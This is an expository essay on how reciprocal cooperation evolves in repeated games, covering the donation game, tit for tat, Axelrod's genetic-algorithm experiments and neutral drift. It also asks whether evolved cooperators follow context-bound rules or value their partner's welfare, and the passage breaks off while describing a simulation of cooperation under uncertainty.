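# Evolved cooperation: a rule tied to its circumstances or a goal of helping the partner

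## How reciprocal cooperation evolves in repeated games

Direct reciprocity is cooperation between two individuals who meet repeatedly and can each base their help on how the other has behaved. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed it in 1971 to explain why unrelated animals might help one another. Biologists and game theorists have since studied it mainly through simple mathematical games and computer simulations, which show when reciprocal behavior spreads through a population. The way these models work raises the separate question of whether an individual that behaves this way has a goal of helping its partner or only follows a rule that benefits it while the partner can respond.

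### The donation game

Most of the theory can be explained with one small game, the donation game. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* (LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) defines it as a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c (the cost) and raises the other player's by b (the benefit), where b is larger than c. Defecting changes neither payoff.

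Let b be 3 and c be 1. If both players cooperate, each receives 3 and gives up 1, for a payoff of 2. If both defect, each gets 0. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets −1 and the defector gets 3.

Suppose the two players will never meet again. If the partner cooperates, a player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, because the defector avoids the cost of cooperating, which is 1. Two players who reason this way both defect and get 0 each, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating. A game with this structure is a prisoner's dilemma, and the donation game is its simplest version.

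To model evolution with the game, theorists imagine a population whose members play it with one another. Each member has a strategy, which specifies what it does after every possible history of play. Its payoffs determine its fitness, the rate at which it leaves offspring with the same strategy or, in models of cultural change, the rate at which others imitate it. Strategies with higher fitness become more common, and this change is called selection.

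When members of a population play single rounds with random partners, selection removes cooperation. If a fraction x of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns 3x − 1 on average and a defector earns 3x. Defectors earn 1 more at every value of x, so cooperators become rarer until none remain. The average payoff is 2x, so in a population that starts with 80% cooperators, it falls from 1.6 to 0.

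### Tit for tat and the chance of meeting again

Repetition can change this result. Let w, the continuation probability, be the chance that the same two players meet for another round. The expected number of rounds is then 1/(1 − w). Players can respond to what happened in earlier rounds, and the best-known way to do so is tit for tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Against tit for tat, a player who defects loses the partner's cooperation in the next round. This is a form of retaliation, which here means any later response by the partner that reduces the defector's payoff, including simply withdrawing help.

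How likely must another round be for tit for tat to hold its own? Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, answers this by comparing it with constant defection, on the assumption that nobody makes mistakes. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round. Each earns b − c in the first round, the same again with probability w in the second, with probability w² in the third, and so on. The sum of this series is (b − c)/(1 − w). A constant defector who meets a tit-for-tat player takes b in the first round. From then on both defect, and neither earns anything more. In a population made up almost entirely of tit-for-tat players, a rare defector therefore does worse than everyone else if

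(b − c)/(1 − w) > b.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives b − c > b − bw, which simplifies to bw > c, or

w > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the chance of another round, w, must exceed one third. The table gives the expected total payoff of a match for one value of w well above this threshold and one below it.

| Player and partner | w = 0.9 | w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat with tit for tat | 20 | 2.5 |
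| Constant defection with tit for tat | 3 | 3 |
| Tit for tat with constant defection | −1 | −1 |
| Constant defection with constant defection | 0 | 0 |

At w = 0.9, a match lasts ten rounds on average, and the defector gives up a total of 20 to get 3 once. At w = 0.2, the average match lasts only 1.25 rounds, so the partner's retaliation matters little and the defector comes out ahead. Tit for tat is the same strategy in both columns, but the payoff structure differs, meaning the rules that set what each combination of moves earns and how often the players meet.

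The condition is a fairly modest result because, as Nowak points out, constant defection is also stable. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors gets −1, while they get 0. Selection favors tit for tat only above a certain frequency. With w = 0.9 and the payoffs above, that frequency works out to one eighteenth of the population, or about 6%. With w = 0.2, selection doesn't favor tit for tat at any frequency.

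Tit for tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980. Axelrod invited people to submit programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each program played every other. Players got 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. Anatol Rapoport submitted tit for tat, which won the first tournament and then the second, against a larger field of entrants who knew the earlier result. For *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving code to run again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat came first in about 63% of the repetitions.

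Tit for tat's success depended on many of the other entries being cooperative strategies that did well with it, and on moves never going wrong by accident. When Knight and colleagues gave every move a 1% chance of being flipped, average cooperation fell from 75% to 65% and tit for tat dropped out of the top ten. It did worse because two tit-for-tat players cannot recover from an accidental defection, which starts a long exchange of retaliation. More forgiving strategies avoid this by sometimes cooperating after a defection.

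More recent simulations suggest that reciprocity can evolve under much harsher terms than earlier work had found. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated strategies made up of probabilities, one for each possible outcome of the last one or two rounds. In populations of 1,000 or 10,000 with frequent mutation, high levels of cooperation evolved in the donation game even when the cost was 99.7% of the benefit. Most of these games had no end, which made the condition on w as easy to meet as possible. Even so, in populations of 100 with rare mutation, donation games tended to stay at low payoffs. Reciprocity can survive where w > c/b, but whether it appears depends on population size, mutation and the strategies available.

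### Axelrod's genetic algorithm

The derivation above compares two strategies that a theorist chose in advance. Axelrod (1987), in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, started from random strategies and let a computer search for good ones. The computer used a genetic algorithm, a search procedure that the computer scientist John Holland had modeled on biological inheritance.

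Axelrod first encoded each strategy as a string of 70 letters, which served as its genes. Each letter was a move, either C (cooperate) or D (defect). Two players choosing between these moves can produce four outcomes in a round, so the last three rounds can have gone in 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways. Sixty-four of the letters gave the strategy's move after each of these histories, such as three rounds of mutual defection. A new match has no history, so the other six letters supplied an imaginary one, made up of both players' moves in the three rounds before the first. There are about 10²¹ possible strings, too many to try one by one.

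Axelrod used eight of the tournament entries as the strings' opponents, because he had found that a strategy's scores against those eight predicted almost perfectly how it would do against the whole field.

1. It generated twenty random strings of 70 letters.
2. It played each string against each of the eight opponents for 151 moves, looking up every move in the table, and gave the string a weighted average of its payoffs as a score.
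3. It allotted matings by score. A string with an average score got one mating, a string one standard deviation above the average got two, and a string one standard deviation below got none.
4. It paired the chosen strings at random and recombined them. Both parents' strings broke at the same point and exchanged parts. If one parent was all C's, the other all D's, and the break came after the third letter, one offspring had three C's followed by sixty-seven D's and the other had three D's followed by sixty-seven C's.
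5. It mutated the offspring by flipping a letter here and there, on average one flip for every two strings.

The twenty offspring replaced their parents, and the cycle began again. Each run lasted fifty generations, and Axelrod did forty runs under identical conditions.

In most runs the result was very close to tit for tat. The median member of the evolved populations scored as well as tit for tat did against the same opponents, and the evolved strategies matched tit for tat's choices 95% of the time. Nearly all of them evolved the same responses, which nobody had written into the program. They kept cooperating after three rounds of mutual cooperation, defected when the partner defected without provocation, resumed cooperating once a spell of defection had ended, whichever side had started it, and kept defecting after three rounds of mutual defection.

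In the other eleven of the forty runs, the populations evolved strategies that did substantially better than tit for tat. These strategies defected on the first move, and sometimes on the second, then chose their next moves based on the opponent's reaction. With most opponents they in effect apologized and settled into cooperation, but they exploited one of the eight opponents that allowed it. Axelrod doubted that such strategies would last in a changing population, since the exploited opponent would become rarer and their advantage would disappear with it. All forty runs used the same scoring, which rewarded only points, and in this environment a strategy could earn more points by exploiting a partner that tolerated it.

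In a second experiment, the strings played one another instead of the eight fixed opponents. In a typical run of the ten, cooperation declined at first, because few random strategies respond to what their partner does, and defecting is the best course against an unresponsive partner. The trend reversed after ten or twenty generations, when some strings had begun to reciprocate cooperation. These strings did very well with each other and lost little to defectors, and as they spread, average scores rose again.

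Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) later repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, evolving tables against more than 170 opponents. Their best table bases each move on the opponent's first two moves and each player's last two. The top strategies in their tournament never defected first, though they exploited weaker opponents that tried to defect. The best table later finished first among 272 strategies that Knight and colleagues assembled. In that tournament, the leading strategies cooperated closely with one another and much less with lower-ranked ones.

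### What the evolved table contains

Each tit-for-tat-like string encodes a table that links each history to a move. No entry records what the partner gains or loses, so nothing in the table could represent the partner's welfare. Axelrod's labels for the strings' habits, "accept an apology" and "don't rock the boat", still encourage readers to describe the strings as friendly or loyal.

The table has no entry for the player's own payoff either. Payoffs appear only in the scoring program, which determines which tables leave offspring, so calling a table selfish is as misleading as calling it kind. The table also has no entry for the probability that the match continues. A table that evolved in long matches would therefore make the same moves in short ones, even though defectors would now outscore it. It cannot adjust, though selection might replace it over the following generations.

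Rapoport's tournament program for tit for tat is an even clearer case. Knight and colleagues print the code. On every turn, the program receives the opponent's last move, its own last move, the turn number, a random number and both players' running scores. It returns the opponent's last move and does not use the other inputs, including the opponent's score.

Axelrod's experiment shows that reciprocal cooperation can evolve without concern for a partner. It does not prove that selection works against such concern. His coding could not represent it, so it could not have evolved in these runs whatever its advantages. An animal or a person might make the same moves for different reasons, and an observer who saw only the moves could not tell what those reasons were.

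Suppose a partner who has always cooperated loses the ability to respond and will keep cooperating no matter what. In the donation game above, defecting now yields 3 a round, cooperating yields 2, and the partner won't retaliate. If the strategy is one of Axelrod's strings, anyone can look up the letter that gives its move. But can we tell what a strategy would do now if we have only a long record of its faithful reciprocity, from when the partner could still retaliate?

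## What separates a rule, a means and a goal

A player with a long record of reciprocity might have copied its partner's moves without regard to their effects, expected to profit from being reliable, or cared how the partner fared. The record alone doesn't show which, so it doesn't establish how the player will treat a partner who can no longer respond. Words like "altruistic" and "selfish" make these possibilities harder to distinguish, partly because biologists and philosophers use them to mean different things.

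### Two meanings of altruism

In biology, an organism behaves altruistically when its behavior lowers its own fitness and raises the fitness of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives the extreme case of sterile ant workers, which spend their lives tending the queen, the nest and the larvae. The definition concerns only effects on reproduction, so it applies even to creatures that have no intentions.

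By this definition, most cooperation in repeated games is not altruistic, although biologists have called it "reciprocal altruism" since Trivers. Each act of help lowers the helper's payoff at the time, but later returns more than make up for it. The entry recommends counting effects on fitness over a whole lifetime. If the payoffs in the earlier game (b = 3, c = 1) are the players' lifetime fitness, then at w = 0.9 a player who meets tit for tat gets 20 by cooperating throughout and 3 by defecting throughout, so cooperating is no sacrifice. At w = 0.2, cooperating gives the player 2.5 instead of 3 and the partner 2.5 instead of −1. The shorter expected match is enough to make the same moves altruistic in the biological sense.

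Most philosophers define a psychological altruist as someone with an ultimate desire for another's welfare, meaning a desire for it as an end in itself (*Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The opposing view, psychological egoism, holds that everyone's ultimate desires are for their own benefit.

Neither biological nor psychological altruism implies the other. Worker ants are biological altruists, but they presumably have no desires about anyone's welfare. A person who dies rescuing a stranger purely in the hope of a reward also lowers their own fitness and raises someone else's without being a psychological altruist. Parents who love their children for the children's sake are psychological altruists, but caring for offspring usually raises a parent's fitness, so it is not biological altruism.

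A motive produced by natural selection can still be unselfish. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* gives the example of thirst. The desire for water may exist only because it helped our ancestors leave offspring, but it is still a desire for water, not for offspring. In the same way, a cooperative tendency that spread because it helped individuals reproduce could be a real desire for the partner's welfare, or it could involve no desire at all.

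### Means and ends

Suppose someone wants an espresso and believes the best place to get one is a bar on Main Street. Together, the want and the belief produce a desire to go to Main Street. This desire is instrumental, because the person has it only as a way of getting the espresso. If they learn that the bar has closed, they stop wanting to go there but still want the espresso. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on empirical approaches argues, such chains of desires have to end somewhere, and the desires at the end are ultimate. An instrumental goal is the object of an instrumental desire, and an ultimate goal is the object of an ultimate one.

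An instrumental goal can concern another's welfare. A manufacturer may want its only supplier to stay in business, and may lend it money in a bad year, because without the supplier it would have nothing to sell. The manufacturer really does want the supplier to survive, but only until it finds a cheaper one. A cooperative goal is an ultimate goal that includes the partner's welfare. A manufacturer with such a goal would not lose it just because the supplier stopped being useful.

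Egoists accept that people often want others to do well, but claim that they always want this for the sake of some benefit to themselves. In a well-known story, Abraham Lincoln was defending this view when he stopped to save some piglets from drowning. His companion took the rescue as a counterexample, but Lincoln replied that he had done it for his own peace of mind, which he would have lost by leaving the old sow to worry. The two agreed about what Lincoln did and that he wanted the piglets to be safe. They disagreed only about whether he wanted this for its own sake or as a means to his peace of mind.

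### Three ways to produce an action

Some helpful behavior involves no chain of desires, whether selfish or kind. *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* (Gęsiarz and Crockett, 2015) traces helping to three decision-making systems. The framework comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how people, animals and machines learn from reward.

The goal-directed system uses a model of the environment to predict the outcome of each available action, then selects the action whose outcome best serves current goals. This takes time and working memory, but the choice can change as soon as the circumstances do.

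The habitual system instead keeps a running value for each action in a given situation, without making such predictions. After each action, it adjusts the value by a fraction of the difference between the actual reward and the expected reward. This takes little computation, but the stored value doesn't record what the reward was. A well-trained rat will therefore keep pressing a lever for sweetened water even after experimenters have made the water repellent to it.

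The Pavlovian system produces evolved responses, such as approaching food and withdrawing from pain, and extends them to signals that have come to predict food or pain. In one kind of experiment, animals learn that a signal predicts food. The experimenter then delivers food only if the animal stays away from the signal. Animals keep approaching it for thousands of trials, even though this gets them no food.

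| System | What selects the action | Does it respond to a change in what the action achieves? | Does it respond to a change in current needs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Predicted outcomes | Yes | Yes |
| Habitual | Past rewards for the action | Only gradually, through new experience | No |
| Pavlovian | Inborn responses to significant events and their signals | No | Yes |

Each system can lead to helping. Gęsiarz and Crockett point out that a goal-directed player can choose tit for tat when future meetings are likely and defect when they are not. The goal-directed system can pursue any goal, so it can also serve a moral principle or a concern for someone else.

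Gęsiarz and Crockett cite an experiment by Crumpler and Grossman to show that helping can resemble habit. Participants could give money to a charity, but the experimenter reduced a separate donation by exactly the amount each participant gave, so the charity received the same total either way. Participants still gave away about 20% of their money. Economists attribute such giving to a "warm glow", a satisfaction in the act itself. Gęsiarz and Crockett suggest that this satisfaction may be what a habit feels like.

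They also suggest that signs of need, such as a sad face, set off a Pavlovian urge to help in people who already feel concern. In some experiments, people who felt empathy for their partner in a prisoner's dilemma cooperated even after the partner had defected. They present both proposals as speculative. Habits are hard to tell from Pavlovian responses, since both are automatic, and they can also be hard to tell from plans. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn that if an experiment fails to make a reward unattractive enough, people acting on a goal will seem to be acting out of habit.

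Habits and Pavlovian responses are context-bound rules, which link a cue to an action without representing the outcome the action serves. Such a rule can work well as long as the cue and the benefit occur together. Birds that care for whatever young are in their nest follow a rule like this. It normally benefits their own offspring, but cuckoos exploit it by laying their eggs in other birds' nests.

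### Four agents

To tell whether an evolved cooperator follows a heuristic or has a cooperative goal, we need to know whether predicted outcomes guide its behavior and whether it values its partner's welfare as an end. These questions need separate answers because an agent can plan carefully and still give its partner's welfare no weight. Four simplified agents illustrate the distinction.

- A copier repeats its partner's last move, whatever the consequences. Tit for tat is a copier that starts by cooperating.
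- A cue-follower reciprocates only when it meets a cue that has signalled possible retaliation in the past, such as the sight of a familiar partner. It does not predict whether retaliation will follow.
- A self-interested planner predicts the consequences of its moves and cooperates only when that raises its own payoff.
- A partner-valuer also predicts consequences, but it gives the partner's payoff a positive weight alongside its own.

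In a long match with a tit-for-tat partner, with the cue present and a first move of cooperation, all four cooperate in every round, so their records are identical. The copier cooperates because the partner did, and the cue-follower because the cue is there. The planner compares 20 with 3. The partner-valuer makes the same comparison and also prefers the outcome in which the partner does well.

The description "reciprocate while retaliation is possible" fits both the cue-follower and the self-interested planner, but for different reasons. Possible retaliation explains why the cue-follower's rule spread, although the rule depends only on the cue. The planner cooperates because it expects retaliation if it defects. If the partner is in sight but can no longer respond, the cue-follower still cooperates, while the planner defects and gets 3 instead of 2. If the partner is out of sight but will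 find out what happened and can respond later, the cue-follower stops reciprocating and the planner continues.

Real people don't fit neatly into these categories, and how much they plan can depend on who benefits. Huang, Du and Zhen (2026), in *Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality*, had 92 adults choose spaceships that each flew to one of two planets, where the rewards drifted up and down. Two pairs of ships served the same planets. Someone who used a model of the routes could learn from one pair that a planet's rewards were high, then pick the ship that flew there from the other pair. Someone who relied only on past rewards had to learn about each pair separately.

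Participants planned less when earning points for an anonymous stranger than for themselves, and they collected fewer points, 624 on average against 662. The difference in planning was modestly smaller among people who gave more weight to others' payoffs in a separate measure. However, people who care more about others do not plan more in general. In a task with no social element, *Proselfs depend more on model-based than model-free learning* found that planning influenced self-interested participants more than prosocial ones. Someone may therefore care about a partner and still act toward them largely out of habit, a mixture that the idealized partner-valuer leaves out.

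### How much weight the partner gets

The difference between the self-interested planner and the partner-valuer comes down to one number. Qi, Vul and Powell (2025), in *An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios*, describe a person's utility as their own payoff plus the other person's payoff multiplied by a weight. Calling that weight alpha gives

utility = own payoff + alpha × partner's payoff.

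If alpha is 0.5, a gain of 2 for the partner is worth as much to the agent as a gain of 1 for itself. The self-interested planner has an alpha of zero. An agent with a negative alpha would be willing to accept a loss to harm its partner.

Consider a single round of the donation game, in which retaliation is impossible. Cooperating costs the agent c and gives the partner b, so it changes the agent's utility by alpha × b − c. The agent therefore cooperates if

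alpha × b > c, or alpha > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, alpha must exceed one third for the agent to cooperate. This condition doesn't depend on the partner's move, because that move affects the agent's utility by the same amount whether the agent cooperates or defects. An agent with an alpha above one third would therefore help even a partner who was about to defect. In a repeated game, it might withhold help if it expected this to bring the partner back to cooperation.

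The threshold c/b also appears in Nowak's condition for tit for tat, w > c/b, and in Hamilton's rule, which gives the condition under which selection favors a gene for helping relatives. In its simplest form, Hamilton's rule is r > c/b, where r measures how closely the two are related (one half for full siblings, one eighth for cousins). These conditions are alike only in their arithmetic, because w, the chance of meeting again, is a fact about the game, r is a fact about ancestry, and only alpha describes what the agent itself values. A high enough w or r can favor helping even in a creature that values nothing.

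A cooperative goal has limits too. With alpha at 0.5 and b at 3, the partner's gain is worth 1.5 to the agent, so the agent stops helping once c rises above 1.5. It still cares about the partner, but its own loss now outweighs that concern. Similarly, some participants in Daniel Batson's experiments on empathy may have wanted to help a stranger but wanted even more to avoid painful electric shocks.

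Agents with a small alpha are easy to mistake for self-interested planners. Suppose alpha is 0.2, b = 3 and c = 1. In a single round, the agent values the partner's gain at 0.6, less than the cost of 1, so it defects. In a long match with a tit-for-tat partner, it cooperates. "Reciprocate while retaliation is possible" therefore describes this agent too, although it values the partner. A single defection against a powerless partner shows only that alpha was too low for the agent to help at that cost. Lowering c would distinguish the two, because the agent with an alpha of 0.2 helps a powerless partner whenever c is below 0.6, while the planner won't help one at any positive cost.

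The small weight can also matter while retaliation is possible. In the short match with w = 0.2, cooperating throughout gives both players 2.5, which is worth 2.5 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 3 to this agent. Defecting throughout gives the agent 3 and the partner −1, which is worth 2.8. The agent therefore prefers to cooperate, whereas the planner defects because 3 is more than 2.5. Neither concern for the partner nor the threat of retaliation is enough to sustain cooperation here alone, but the two together are.

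How could someone measure alpha? A choice between $5 for oneself and $10 for another person shows only whether alpha is above or below 0.5. Qi and colleagues replace a series of such choices with a single slider. Moving it to position x changes the chooser's own payoff by −ax² and the other person's by 2ax, where a is a positive number that sets the scale. The chooser's utility then changes by

−ax² + alpha × 2ax,

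which is highest at x = alpha. The position that a person prefers is their alpha, if they value money in the way the formula assumes.

Qi and colleagues say that the measured alpha sums several motives, among them social norms, reputation and direct concern for the other person's well-being, so we can't tell from it why the other's payoff matters to the chooser. A person might score 0.5 while hoping that generosity will benefit them later. The partner-valuer's alpha is defined as the weight on the partner's payoff as an end, and a measured alpha could be larger than that for purely strategic reasons.

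### Cases that strain the definitions

A person may help because they have an ultimate desire to obey a norm, such as "return favors". They then want the partner to receive the favor only because the norm requires it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats such a desire as neither egoistic nor altruistic. Batson used the name "principlism" for the version in which the norm is a moral principle, and wrote in 2011 that there was no clear evidence on whether people have such ultimate goals. The entry treats the problem as larger than Batson allowed, since people may want to comply with any of their culture's countless norms, most of which are not moral principles.

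A norm-follower doesn't fit any of the four agents. It can plan carefully how to comply, but it isn't pursuing its own benefit, and it gives the partner's welfare no weight as an end. Suppose the benefit of a favor falls from 3 to 0.5 while the cost stays at 1. A partner-valuer would now help only if alpha were above 2, that is, if it valued the partner's payoff more than twice as much as its own. A norm-follower who wants to return favors would still return this one. Whether a norm-follower would keep cooperating with a partner who had lost all power depends on what the norm covers. "Return favors" would still apply, but "deal fairly with your equals" might not. So if someone keeps cooperating after the partner can no longer retaliate, that isn't enough to establish a cooperative goal. The people who gave to a charity that gained nothing from it may also have been following a norm rather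 than a habit.

A person can also acquire a concern for others through reward. Piccinini and Schulz (2018) argue in *The Ways of Altruism* that the usual definitions of altruism consider only what a desire is for and ignore how it arose. They call an ultimate desire for another's welfare "classical" altruism if it does not come from a selfish mechanism, for example if it comes from an inborn disposition that evolved partly because it benefited others. They call it "non-classical" if it comes from a mechanism that evolved only because it served its owner, and their main example is learning from reward. They suggest that soldiers come to care about their comrades through training, shared rewards and punishments, and the bonds that form along the way. The soldiers' concern is similar in content to that of family members but has a different origin.

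If these soldiers now want their comrades to be safe as an end in itself, they have a cooperative goal by definition, even though rewards first taught them to want it. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes the non-classical category more loosely and includes instrumental desires. On that reading, the manufacturer that wants its only supplier to survive would be an altruist of sorts, and the distinction between a means and an end would be lost. Piccinini and Schulz's own definition keeps the distinction by requiring an ultimate desire.

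A desire can need rewards to survive without having reward as its aim. The philosopher Michael Slote argued otherwise in 1964, drawing on a behaviorist theory that psychologists have since largely abandoned. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reasoned that if altruistic desires die out once all the rewards behind them stop, they were never ultimate, only means to those rewards. But a self-interested planner stops helping as soon as it learns that helping no longer brings rewards, while a trained concern might fade only after many unrewarded acts. Until then, the soldier would still accept losses for a comrade's sake. Piccinini and Schulz predict, but do not claim to have shown, that such dispositions last for long periods without further encouragement.

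The soldier's concern fading slowly would not be enough to distinguish it from a habit, since a habit can also outlast its rewards. But if the usual way of helping stopped working, a soldier who wanted the comrade to be safe would look for another way, while one acting out of habit would repeat the old action.

The last case is a simple program, such as Rapoport's tit for tat, which does not use either player's score. Piccinini and Schulz count any motivational state that represents what to pursue as a desire, including a bare urge to help someone. They exclude reflexes and other automatic responses that represent no goal. A cow that releases milk by reflex helps the farmer, but the reflex is neither altruistic nor egoistic, and neither is tit for tat.

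Piccinini and Schulz add that selfishness is not the default explanation of helpful behavior. Automatic mechanisms probably evolved before desires and are easier for evolution to produce, so if any explanation should be the default, it is that one. This seems right for a bacterium or an insect, but it is much less helpful for people, who have desires and whose behavior may come from any of the sources above.

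A slightly longer program is harder to classify. Suppose that, for each possible move, it adds half of its partner's payoff to its own, and then makes the move with the higher total. In a single round with b = 3, it cooperates at a cost of 1.4 and defects at a cost of 1.6. It meets the definition of a partner-valuer, although it may be only a few lines long. Piccinini and Schulz deliberately take no position on what counts as a representation, and many people would say that a program this simple doesn't want anything, including for its partner to do well. But one can predict from the calculation how it will treat a partner who can't retaliate, without deciding whether it has desires.

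## Why selection within one game leaves motives open

Someone who can read an agent's program can predict how the agent will treat a powerless partner. Natural selection acts on the program only through the payoffs the agent earns in the encounters it actually has, so it can favor cooperation without favoring any particular reason for it.

1. Selection makes a mechanism more or less common according to the payoffs its owners earn, and those payoffs depend on how the owners and their partners behave.
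2. Different mechanisms can produce the same behavior in every situation that arises.
3. A game with a single payoff structure gives rise to only a few kinds of situation.

If all three hold, selection in such a game doesn't settle which of the mechanisms evolves.

### How far the premises hold

A mechanism can affect its owner's fitness without changing the owner's moves. If the effort of planning reduced a player's score by 0.5 per match, a planner would score 19.5 where a copier scored 20, and selection would favor the copier. But this reduction wouldn't separate a self-interested planner from a partner-valuer, because both plan, and multiplying the partner's payoff by a weight adds very little work. Motives could also affect payoffs if partners could detect them, but players in games like Axelrod's respond only to moves.

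In computer models, different mechanisms can produce exactly the same behavior. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, represent strategies as finite state automata, simple machines that are always in one of a finite number of states. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. An automaton with a single state that defects behaves the same as one with fifty states that all defect, so the two earn the same payoffs against every opponent. Evolving programs often accumulate parts that don't affect their behavior, which computer scientists call bloat.

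A distinguishing situation is one in which agents that behaved alike during selection would act differently. The table gives the moves of the four agents described earlier (the copier, the cue-follower, the self-interested planner and the partner-valuer) in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, when the partner has cooperated so far. While the partner can respond, it plays tit for tat and w is 0.9.

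| Situation | Copier | Cue-follower | Self-interested planner | Partner-valuer (alpha = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner in sight, able to respond | C | C | C | C |
| Partner in sight, no longer able to respond | C | C | D | C |
| Partner out of sight, able to find out and respond later | C | D | C | C |
| Partner in sight, no longer able to respond, and gaining only 0.5 from help | C | C | D | D |

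In a repeated game with fixed rules, only the situation in the top row occurs. The partner can always respond if there is another round, and the benefit is always 3. The chance of another round is 0.9 after every round, including the one that turns out to be the last, so a planner always has the same reason to cooperate. All four agents earn an average of 20 per match, so selection doesn't favor any of them.

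Partners who play differently create more situations, even if the payoffs stay the same. Against a constant defector, a partner-valuer with an alpha of 0.5 keeps helping because it values the partner's gain more than its own loss. It loses 10 over an average match, whereas tit for tat loses 1. In a population that always contains some defectors, selection would therefore work against any alpha above one third.

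Unconditional cooperators cooperate whatever their partner does, so a self-interested planner that recognized one would defect throughout and earn 30, while a copier would earn 20. But an agent with an alpha of 0.2 would make the same moves as the planner against all three kinds of partner. It would cooperate with tit for tat, stop cooperating with the defector and exploit the unconditional cooperator. Selection with varied partners can therefore eliminate strong concern for them, and perhaps copying too, without distinguishing weak concern from none.

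### Neutral drift and untested responses

Chance can change the mix of strategies in a population without changing anyone's behavior. In a population of tit-for-tat players with a few unconditional cooperators, everyone cooperates in every round and earns the same, 20 per match with the values above, so selection favors neither strategy. But in a finite population some members happen to leave more offspring than others, so the share of unconditional cooperators rises and falls at random, a process biologists call neutral drift. If a population of 500 contains one unconditional cooperator, its descendants have a 1 in 500 chance of eventually taking over, the same as any other member's descendants.

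The effects of drift appear when someone defects. Let y be the fraction of unconditional cooperators. A rare constant defector earns 3 from a match with a tit-for-tat player and 30 from a match with an unconditional cooperator, so on average it earns

3(1 − y) + 30y = 3 + 27y.

The other players still earn about 20. The defector earns more than they do once y exceeds 17/27, or about 63%. Below that level, the tit-for-tat players retaliate enough to protect the unconditional cooperators as well.

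García and van Veelen call this an indirect invasion, because defectors cannot spread among tit-for-tat players until another strategy has become common by neutral drift. They argue that every equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma is open to some invasion of this kind, including populations of defectors. Among constant defectors, a player that defects first and then copies its partner also earns 0, so it can become common by drift. A strategy that opens with two cooperative moves can then establish cooperation with these players and spread. In simulations with populations of 512 and 1,024, cooperation repeatedly rose and collapsed. The simulations used the payoffs of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, plus 1 for each player in every round, and w was 0.75.

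Drift is possible here because a strategy specifies a move after every possible history, and most histories never occur. Ten rounds can play out in 4¹⁰ ways, about a million, but a population of tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators produces only one, unbroken mutual cooperation. A strategy called Grim, which responds to a single defection by defecting forever, would also always cooperate in this population. The three strategies range from complete forgiveness to none, but nobody defects, so this difference doesn't affect their fitness.

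Most of an Axelrod string can be equally irrelevant. When two of his strings cooperate throughout a match, each uses at most four of its 64 entries for possible histories: one for three rounds of mutual cooperation, and up to three for the opening rounds, when the history still includes imaginary moves. A mutation in any other entry would not change the string's score in that match.

Occasional mistakes bring more of these entries into use. If players sometimes defect by accident, selection can act on whether their partners forgive them. But mistakes don't create a partner who has permanently lost the ability to respond, so even in a game with many mistakes, selection may never act on how players treat such a partner.

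### What decides between mechanisms

If several mechanisms earn the same payoffs, which one evolves depends partly on what variation is available. Axelrod's strings, for example, could not encode valuing a partner. In García and van Veelen's simulations, any automaton can eventually arise, but some appear much sooner than others because mutations modify existing automata. García and van Veelen argue that how new strategies arise affects the level of cooperation more than how sophisticated the strategies can be.

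Selection can also favor simpler mechanisms, since one with fewer parts may need fewer mutations to build and less energy to run. But a rule isn't always simpler than a goal. Axelrod's table is longer than the program that adds half of the partner's payoff to its own, although that program also needs some way to predict payoffs.

The simplicity of evolved automata can even depend on arbitrary mutation rates. García and van Veelen chose the rates at which mutations added and deleted states so that their automata would stop growing, mainly because large ones slowed the computer down. With fewer deletions, the automata would probably have been larger, even where the extra states made no difference to play.

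Chance could still determine which mechanism a population ends up with. Two populations could start with the same mixture of copiers and partner-valuers, live under the same rules and end up with different mechanisms because of drift, even if their records of cooperation were identical.

### Two mechanisms for one-off cooperation

In laboratory experiments, people often cooperate with anonymous strangers they will never meet again. Many researchers have concluded that reciprocity can't explain this, since a one-off encounter offers no chance of future cooperation. This conclusion assumes that agents can tell which encounters are one-off. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) questioned that assumption in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*. They tested two mechanisms for dealing with this uncertainty, and the results show how selection for the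 same behavior can act on different parts of an agent.

In each simulation, 500 agents evolved for 10,000 generations. In every generation, the program paired the agents at random and made each pair's encounter either one-off or repeated, with repeated encounters having a fixed chance of another round after each round. At the start of an encounter, each agent chose whether to play tit for tat or to defect throughout. Agents then reproduced in proportion to their fitness, which was their payoff plus a baseline of 10. Of their offspring, 5% had a small mutation in the part of the decision process that was free to evolve.

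Before choosing, each agent received a cue, a single number summarizing everything it could notice about the partner and the setting. In real life, a familiar accent might suggest future meetings, and being far from home might suggest the opposite. The cues followed two overlapping bell curves, one for one-off encounters and one for repeated encounters, each with a standard deviation of 1. In the main examples, the one-off curve was centered on −1 and the repeated curve on +1, and half the pairs were of each type.

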